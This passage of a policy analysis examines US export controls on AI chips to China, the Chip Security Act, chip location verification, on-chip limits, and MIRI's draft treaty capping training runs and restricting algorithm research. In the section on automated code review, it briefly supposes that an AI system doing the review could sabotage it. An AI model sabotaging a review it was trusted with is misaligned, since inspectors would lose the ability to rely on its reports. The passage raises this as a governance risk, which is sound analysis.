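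Moonshot depends heavily on rented chips and prefers overseas providers, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all overseas compute. Its competitor Zhipu, also called Z.ai, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source said the new rule could delay the release until 2027, but also that American safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

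Domestic chips are the main alternative. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies want. One of China's largest data centres, a site in Inner Mongolia filled with Huawei chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing power of the largest American one. Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical to determining whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

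Most estimates put Chinese models three to nine months behind American ones. Before the new rule, The Economist put the lag at around six months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Mozilla estimate from September that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind. It also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests the gap could grow to nine months, largely because of the measures against distillation.

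In late November the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed how it calculates the index, and Chinese models did relatively badly on the added tests, so part of the apparent widening of the gap comes from the new method. The gap between public models is also weak evidence about unreleased models in either country.

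### Whether efficiency replaces chips

Critics of the controls, including Chatham House, argue that a policy centred on hardware no longer suits AI. Four years after the first restrictions, Chinese developers were about half a year behind their American competitors, and DeepSeek had trained strong models with a fraction of the compute those competitors used. The controls also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the new rule would slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but was great news for domestic chipmakers, which now have the whole Chinese market. If those chipmakers catch up, the United States will have lost sales and influence. Critics also say that rules on renting compute mostly shift demand to providers that check their customers less carefully.

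Defenders of the controls reply that efficiency and chips complement each other. A method that doubles what one chip can do is worth more to a developer with more chips, and some of the most valuable methods work best at large scale. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that total computing power, the number of chips times their quality, matters most. He expected Huawei's chips to stall because its manufacturers could not move to a more advanced process. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, used the same argument in December 2025 against selling the H200, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*.

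Chinese companies' accounts of their own operations support the defenders of export controls. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed in the past year, partly for lack of compute. DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to prioritise training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing K3. An efficient final training run does not remove these shortages, because a company also needs chips to test ideas and to serve its users, and a popular model takes more chips to serve.

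These reports do not show how much the controls contributed to the shortage. American developers run short of chips too, and demand for AI has grown everywhere. A company that trails its competitors also has an incentive to blame a shortage. But several companies have complained and have changed their services at some commercial cost, so the shortage itself is hard to doubt.

No one can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved without the controls. A six-month lag might mean that the controls failed, or that Chinese companies would otherwise have caught up. DeepSeek might have developed its efficient training methods without the controls, since everyone who trains large models wants to save money. The controls were also never fully in force, because Chinese companies bought H800s, rented Blackwells and used smuggled chips. Their results therefore partly reflect how well the controls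 were enforced. Beijing has also restricted H200 imports, so American controls did not cause the whole chip shortage.

The new rule may provide a better comparison, because it affects companies differently. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than developers that mix Nvidia and domestic hardware. If Moonshot falls further behind those developers during 2027, that would be evidence that rented compute mattered. However, American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at about the same time, which complicates the comparison. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects those safeguards to affect post-training first, and the loss of compute to affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. The type of release that is delayed may therefore help to distinguish the two causes. Chan thinks the gap with American models will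 widen in the near term, but that a switch to domestic chips could eventually leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions.

### ChinaTalk's six months

According to the headline of ChinaTalk's analysis, the new rule gives the United States six more months, meaning that Chinese developers reach a given amount of frontier compute six months later than they would without the rule. The model counts installed chips, including rented ones, in clusters of more than 2,000.

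ChinaTalk finds that each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops adds slightly over a month to the delay, measured at the end of 2028. The share it stops depends on the rule's scope, on how many licences BIS approves and on leakage. As a rough reconstruction, let $s$ be the share of rented compute within the rule's scope, $a$ the share of this that BIS licenses, and $\ell$ the share of the remainder that continues illegally. The rule then stops

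$$R = s(1-a)(1-\ell)$$

If the scope is 95 per cent, BIS approves a fifth and a quarter of the rest leaks, $R$ is 57 per cent. At 1.1 months of delay for every 10 percentage points, the delay is about 6.3 months. If BIS approved half instead, the delay would be about 3.9 months. These inputs are illustrative, but they show that a six-month delay requires the rule to stop somewhat more than half of the rented compute. ChinaTalk attributes about half of the spread in its results to uncertainty about this share.

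The estimated six-month delay is easier to explain if the rule also prevents further growth in rentals, because removing today's rented chips would not be enough. Those chips make up a third of China's frontier compute, so stopping 55 per cent of them removes about 18 per cent of the total. That sets China back six months only if its frontier compute would otherwise have grown about 1.5-fold a year, which looks slow. Data centres in Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam, with probable Chinese tenants, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026 alone. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to install 1.12 million H200s in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as much compute as all the chips now rented, and BIS returned the applications without action.

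The six-month estimate excludes any effect of the limits on foreign chip factories, which could add to the delay. But it overstates the likely delay in capability. ChinaTalk expects the gap in model capability to be narrower than the gap in compute, because followers learn from leaders and can distil or steal their models.

### A simple model of the delay

Better algorithms shorten the delay in capability for another reason, which a simple formula can show. Suppose that the effective compute available to Chinese developers grows by a factor of $G$ each year, and that a control divides their supply of chips by $k$. They then need enough extra time for growth to make up the factor $k$. If the delay is $d$ years, $G^d = k$, so

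$$\text{months of delay} = 12 \times \frac{\log k}{\log G}$$

With no algorithmic progress, $G$ is just the growth in hardware, for which four is a plausible value. Threefold algorithmic progress raises $G$ to 12, and tenfold progress raises it to 40:

| Compute lost | $k$ | Delay at $G = 4$ | Delay at $G = 12$ | Delay at $G = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 3.5 months | 2.0 months | 1.3 months |
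| Half | 2 | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 2.3 months |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 19.9 months | 11.1 months | 7.5 months |

The first row corresponds to a sudden loss of all the rented frontier compute in ChinaTalk's model. The second shows how a delay in compute becomes a shorter delay in capability. If a developer's hardware grows fourfold a year, losing half of it sets the developer back six months in chips. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the same loss sets it back only 3.3 months in effective compute.

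If export controls halve a Chinese developer's computing power, the developer has half the effective compute it would otherwise have had, however fast algorithms improve. The controls therefore preserve the American lead as a ratio. But faster algorithmic progress shortens the delay they cause, because every developer's effective compute grows more each month, and this leaves less time to prepare for a dangerous capability.

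In the model, the cut is permanent and happens once, hardware and algorithms afterwards improve as fast as before, capability depends only on effective compute, and companies cut training in proportion to their total supply. DeepSeek's limits on its chatbot suggest that companies instead restrict service to users to protect training, which would shorten the delay. Learning from the leaders' models would shorten it further. But fewer chips mean fewer experiments, which could slow algorithmic progress and lengthen the delay.

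A control that slows growth has a larger effect over time. Suppose it reduces hardware growth from fourfold to twofold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, so that $G$ falls from 12 to 6. After two years, Chinese developers would be 6.7 months behind where they would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory slow growth by limiting how quickly China can expand its own production. The remote-access rule could also slow growth if it stops new rentals.

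Individual companies can lose a larger share of their compute than the national average. Moonshot's source estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027, about six months later than the company's usual schedule implies. In the model, that delay corresponds to losing half of the company's compute at $G = 4$, or about 70 per cent at $G = 12$. Either loss would be plausible for a developer that rents most of its chips abroad, although Reuters reports that safeguards against distillation have also slowed Moonshot.

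## Chips with built-in monitoring and limits

To comply with BIS's remote-access rule, a chip seller has to rely largely on what a data centre says about its customers. Chips could supply some of the evidence, such as a signal showing their location or a count of the operations they have done. Congress is close to requiring location checks for AI chips sold abroad. Meters and expiring licences, which would limit how people use a chip, are still designs.

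### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and supporters in both parties later worked to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, the Act received the last approval it needed for inclusion, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The package still needed a final vote, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. As of November, the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

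*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for every covered chip sent abroad. The mechanism would have to help verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to China or another country under an American arms embargo. Commerce could accept site inspections, formal statements from a trusted company that it still controls its chips, signals between the chip and a trusted server, or another method that gives enough confidence. It could also set stricter requirements for buyers in some regions.

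The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It does not cover chips inside the United States or chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. Commerce could waive the requirements if they overburdened American companies while foreign chips without such mechanisms were plentiful.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so companies could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive. She also criticises the deadlines. The 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to require basic mechanisms, half the time it has now, and stronger ones might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the dates are in the bill's text. The March 2026 version she quotes required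 Commerce to make companies report chips whose location they could not confirm, whereas Huizenga's June version only allows Commerce to do so.

Supporters point to smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Supporters also argue that tracking could help trade. According to the original bill, posted by Representative Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), shipments to partner countries are expected to become larger and faster once the government can detect diversion.

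The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in October Nvidia was still describing diversion as insignificant.

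Nvidia changed its position on 30 November, days before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the company will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free tracking software. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that tracking works against a determined smuggler.

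### How signal delay limits distance

Checking a chip's location relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A typical check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip's key. Because the number was new, nobody could have recorded the reply earlier.
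4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

If the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal travels at speed $v$, then the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It therefore cannot be in Hainan, in China's far south, which is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

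Someone trying to cheat can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip's key is nearby, while a slow one could mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. Timing replies to several servers in different places can narrow the area. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, which is what enforcing an export control requires. The same group found that signals were the cheapest of the Act's options, and MIT Technology Review considered them the hardest to evade, as Infobae reports.

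The location check has gaps. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, a different device near the server can respond in place of the chip, which may already be in China. A chip that stays offline never responds, which gives inspectors a reason to visit but does not show them where to look. The check also does not identify who is using the chip, so it would not expose a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia.

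Versions of this technology are already in use. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses communication delays and other server data to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A program on the customer's server collects the data and sends it to Nvidia. The tool can confirm cryptographically that hardware is genuine only on Blackwell and newer chips, which excludes the H100 and H200, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia has not said when it will start requiring emerging overseas cloud providers to use the tool, or how auditors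 will verify locations.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s in large clusters abroad.

### Meters, licences and flexible guarantees

Enforcing rules on how chips are used requires more information than where they are. Some of that information is available without new chips, because cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Ansari also describes software that recognises AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. The software was right 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

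On-chip meters would count operations directly. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and data transfers, for use in debugging. A chipmaker could add a maximum count, set by a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach but also the weakest, because the counters are accessible to firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, and were not designed to resist tampering.

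A stronger proposal, by James Petrie, would spread small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that decreases as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables the circuits it guards until the chip receives a new licence with a valid signature. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each is exposed to physical tampering.

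Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) instead put enforcement in a single secure processor, which sits inside a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and checks every instruction and data transfer that goes in or out. It could apply more complicated rules than an allowance, such as a limit on one training run across many chips, and its owners could update those rules after sale. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but a single successful attack defeats it. Nobody has published how much the checks would slow the chip.

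| Mechanism | What it shows or limits | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chips and hours per customer | In use |
| Location by signal delay | Where a chip is | In use, without proof against determined smugglers |
| Workload classification | Whether a cluster is training AI | Tested with cooperative operators |
| Existing chip counters | Operations, memory and data traffic | In use for debugging, not for regulation |
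| Expiring licences on the chip | Whether and how much a chip can run | Design |
| FlexHEG | Any rule that the secure processor can check | Design |

A regulator cannot tell from a count of operations what they were for. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about $10^{21}$ operations a month. A thousand chips, each allowed that many operations, could train a $10^{24}$ FLOP model in a month or run a chatbot for the same period. An authority that reduced the allowance to prevent the training run would also restrict the chatbot. To limit training alone, the hardware has to detect training and add up the operations of chips that train one model together, which is why FlexHEG monitors data transfers as well as operations.

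Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. This goes well beyond the Chip Security Act, which would help the government find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Tom's Hardware notes that preventing a chip from starting is much harder than locating it.

### Hardware takes years and methods take months

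Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip meters or licences. It would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, making the total 5.5 to 8 years. Meanwhile, the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls at least threefold each year on most estimates.

Suppose that engineers start work today on a chip that refuses to take part in any training run above $10^{25}$ FLOP, because a dangerous model takes that much. Training it would occupy about 800 H100s for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed. By the time each measure takes effect, the requirement would have fallen as follows:

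| Measure | Years from now | H100s needed for a year, at threefold progress | At tenfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Chip Security Act, basic mechanisms | 1 | 265 | 80 |
| Chip Security Act, stronger mechanisms at the latest date | 4 | 10 | under 1 |
| Limits on the chip, fastest estimate | 5.5 | 2 | under 1 |
| Limits on the chip, slowest estimate | 8 | under 1 | under 1 |

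With threefold progress and the fastest schedule, training the dangerous model would take about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP by the time the chips were common, so a fixed limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP would not prevent it. The table extends rates from a few recent years much further than the evidence supports, and a chip also needs enough memory to train a large model. Even so, the fixed limit would remain useful only if progress slowed very sharply.

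The H800's slow links are an example of a hardware limit that lost much of its effect, because DeepSeek learned to work around them. BIS tightened its rule in 2023, but the change could not slow down the H800s already in China.

More efficient training does not make a location check less accurate, because the check relies on the speed of light. But each missing chip matters more as the number needed to train a given model falls. If an exporter can account for 99 per cent of 100,000 chips, the missing 1,000 would be enough to train the model in the example today. If training efficiency triples each year, fewer than 90 would be enough in two years, and the exporter would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of the chips to rule that out.

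### What updates can and cannot fix

FlexHEG's updatable rules partly address this objection. A regulator could write a lower limit, sign it and send it out, and the secure processor would check the signature before replacing the old rule. Chips already in use would follow the new limit within days. The regulator could also correct a bad definition, for example by counting the compute that goes into generating training data. But an update cannot add a sensor, so if a new training method depends on something the processor doesn't measure, the regulator has to wait for new hardware.

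Expiring licences provide some of the same flexibility with simpler hardware, because the regulator can change the allowance at each renewal. Shorter licences let the regulator change the rules more often, but data centres would also shut down sooner after a fault in the licensing system.

Neither approach reaches chips that companies have already sold without the necessary hardware. Barnett thinks it is considerably easier to track new production than existing chips, especially smuggled ones, which often have no formal records. These chips wear out, but better algorithms make the surviving ones more useful. If $U$ is the present stock of unmonitored chips, $a$ the share that fails each year and $g$ the yearly gain in efficiency, then after $t$ years the stock can do as much as

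$$U\,\big[(1-a)\,g\big]^t$$

chips could do with today's methods. Take 10,000 H100s, of which a quarter fail each year, and threefold progress. After four years only about 3,200 still work, but they can do what about 256,000 could do now. For the stock to become less dangerous, more than two thirds of the chips would have to fail every year.

Whoever holds the key used to sign rule changes could lower the limit for a rival's data centres or refuse to renew their licences, and so could anyone who stole the key. Foreign buyers may prefer chips without such controls, even if they are slower. An agreement could require signatures from several governments, but then any of them could block an update while algorithms kept improving. A government that refused to sign could shut the chips down if licences expire by default, or keep an outdated limit in place if the old rule stays in force.

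Owners could also attack the hardware, since it sits in their buildings for years. Ansari argues that regulators should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, which inspectors can find afterwards, because this is more realistic than demanding chips that nobody can break into. This works for known data centres that admit inspectors, but not for chips in hidden ones. Spreading training over many small sites would also weaken monitoring based on large clusters.

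Updates help least once a dangerous capability needs only a few chips. In the example, the regulator could lower the limit from $10^{25}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, but two H100s could reach that in a year. The regulator would then have to use the secure processors to police small companies and university laboratories, where most training is harmless. People could also switch to gaming chips, which the Chip Security Act does not cover. Covering them would put a government-controlled processor into ordinary home computers, and the chips people already own would still lack one.

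## A draft treaty that caps training and restricts algorithm research

Better algorithms weaken a limit on chips even if everyone complies with it. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty that would restrict both chips and the search for better algorithms, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and bring in as many other countries as possible.

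MIRI is not a neutral source, since its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours a scenario that ends in an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI. Scher's study of how to verify research restrictions and Barnett's study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI also come from MIRI. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which introduced an earlier version of the treaty, warns that its writers are not policy experts and may have made foolish mistakes.

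### Limits on training runs and clusters

The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the treaty, above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Banned |

The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, which only triggers extra duties. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the draft allows. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B would have stayed just under the limit, although inspectors would have had to approve it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose $10^{24}$ because they thought models trained with that much compute were not yet dangerous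 with the methods of 2025, and because it left some margin for better methods.

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments cannot stop people from running those models, but they could use the treaty's lower limit for older models to stop people from improving them with a lot of further training.

A developer who wants to use more than $10^{22}$ FLOP in a training run would have to submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt narrow uses such as medical technology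 and self-driving cars, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

To enforce these limits, the draft treaty would give countries 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. By comparison, the American remote-access rule starts at 758 H100s. The draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, to make it harder to split a large training run among many small clusters.

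The limit on clusters works by making an illegal run slow. With 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach the ban after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 0.5 \times 1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 2 \text{ years}$$

A small undeclared cluster would pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week, so its owner could easily evade monitoring but would need much longer to break the ban.

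Enforcing even this limit would be hard. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think data centres with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

### Why lowering the ceiling is not enough

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 essay for TIME, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that governments would lower as algorithms became more efficient. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presented a draft treaty for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development.

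The 2025 draft keeps the ceiling adjustable. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could prevent a lower ceiling from lasting longer.

Even if nobody blocked the changes, Scher and colleagues think a falling ceiling would fail. The clusters that inspectors have to monitor shrink each year by $g$, the yearly factor of catch-up progress. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents shrinks to a single chip after

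$$t = \frac{\log 16}{\log g}$$

years. At threefold progress, the rate Scher and colleagues use, that takes about 2.5 years. At tenfold progress it takes 1.2.

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs. The limit would reach home computers next, after 3.5 to 4.6 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, or after about two years if they improve tenfold. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

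Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute requirements 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. After another discovery of that size, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to two, and inspectors would have to find all the newly illegal clusters before anyone used the method. Governments would see the treaty becoming unstable if progress were steady, but a jump might give them little warning.

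A different approach to AI could also need far less compute than deep learning, the training of large neural networks that current AI depends on. A training limit designed for deep learning might then be far too high to constrain the new approach. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments must restrict the research itself. They call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but think that if governments controlled only chips, better algorithms would keep raising capabilities.

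### What Article VIII would restrict

Article VIII of the draft covers four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips and their components;
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs.

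The draft restricts efficient chips partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. It allows research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, if that research does not advance general abilities. Its definition of the methods behind frontier models includes choosing and generating training data, which matters because much recent progress may come from better data.

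The technical body would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Countries would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review, and ban prohibited research, including funding, teaching and publishing it. The wording is broad so that companies cannot escape it by dividing the work between countries. If a firm in one country employed a researcher in another who ran experiments on chips in a third, all three governments would be responsible.

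The closest precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even when a private researcher discovers it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

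Scientists have also restricted their own research. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that a rule is politically possible, not that it would work for AI. Another of their examples is less encouraging. American controls on encryption lasted until 1996, but by then the government had failed to keep the RSA algorithm from spreading.

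### Detecting forbidden research

Research is harder to detect than a large training run, because many new methods take only a few chips to develop. Scher lists 28 measures that might help, a few of which prevent violations rather than detect them:

| Target | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review, review before publication |
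| Monitored chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, checks on what AI models are asked to do |
| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Stopping the development or release of models that can do AI research |

He considers three kinds of violator: governments with secret data centres, established AI companies, and academics or small groups with few resources. Secret projects, unlike companies that have declared themselves, have to be found before anyone can inspect them.

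**Whistleblower rewards.** People inside a secret project may be the best source of evidence about it. Scher bases the rewards on a programme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. Informants can remain anonymous, and the law protects them from retaliation. The draft treaty would also cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would have countries offer asylum to informants and their families, which matters most to people who expose their own government. But the SEC funds its rewards from penalties, and a government that runs a secret AI project is unlikely to pay any. The treaty body would therefore need another source of money.

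**Researcher interviews.** American and Chinese officials would question people who used to do restricted research or who now work in related fields. The researcher's own government could observe, to prevent misconduct. Inspectors already have the right to interview staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The number of interviews depends on whom officials choose to include. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Officials could regularly interview several thousand people, but not everyone able to run a small experiment. Interviewees can also lie. Scher and colleagues suggest research into lie detection, but note that polygraphs have not been shown to be reliable for screening.

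Full-time auditors would work inside organisations that could easily return to forbidden research, such as former frontier developers that still run their old models. An auditor can notice when a team stops discussing its work or when its use of chips doesn't match its stated projects. The American nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. But those inspectors work for their own country's regulator, while AI companies would have to admit auditors from a rival power, who could learn trade secrets even if they found no violation.

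**Code review.** Automated review would reduce that exposure. An AI system would read all of an organisation's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs, and report only suspected violations to inspectors. It might report that a program contains a new training algorithm without revealing how the algorithm works. Inspectors would need proof that the organisation had submitted all its code. They would also have to trust the AI system, which could lack the necessary skill, be fooled by deliberately deceptive code, or sabotage the review.

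A similar check on monitored data centres could catch the results of secret research. If a hidden team found a better method using a few dozen chips, it might want to train a large model on a monitored cluster to get the full benefit. Inspectors there would notice that the method is not on the approved list. The check works best for methods like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Inspectors would miss a method that helps small models, because the team could use it on its own chips.

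### How much longer the limits would last

Scher expects many researchers to stop and investors to withdraw simply because the work has become illegal. He estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

A simple model shows how much the estimate matters. Let $e$ be the share of research effort that remains. If progress slows in proportion to $e^{\lambda}$, the limit of 16 chips shrinks to one after

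$$t = \frac{\log 16}{e^{\lambda} \log g}$$

years. With $\lambda = 1$, a tenth of the effort produces a tenth of the progress. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing most of them may cost less than that. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a tenth of the effort still produces about a third of the progress.

| Effort that remains | $g = 3$, $\lambda = 1$ | $g = 3$, $\lambda = 0.5$ | $g = 10$, $\lambda = 1$ | $g = 10$, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
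|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 10% | 25 years | 8 years | 12 years | 4 years |
| 1% | 250 years | 25 years | 120 years | 12 years |

The model is only an illustration, but a treaty meant to last for decades needs results from the more favourable part of this table. If a tenth of the research effort continues, the treaty lasts for decades only with threefold progress and a slowdown proportional to the cut in effort. Having fewer chips for experiments could slow research further and extend these times, while automated research would shorten them all.

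Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems right for a strict limit that has to hold for years, because without restrictions it would last only two and a half years even in the most favourable column. The evidence that the restrictions would work is much weaker, since the estimate of how much research effort would remain is one researcher's guess.

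### Objections to the research ban

The ban would stop people from studying, teaching and publishing ideas that are harmless in themselves. Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about this, but defend it as the minimum needed to prevent superintelligence. They hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. Whether it is justified depends mainly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify it, and that many experts put the risk at around that level. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower, or that better safety methods will arrive in time, has little reason to accept the ban.

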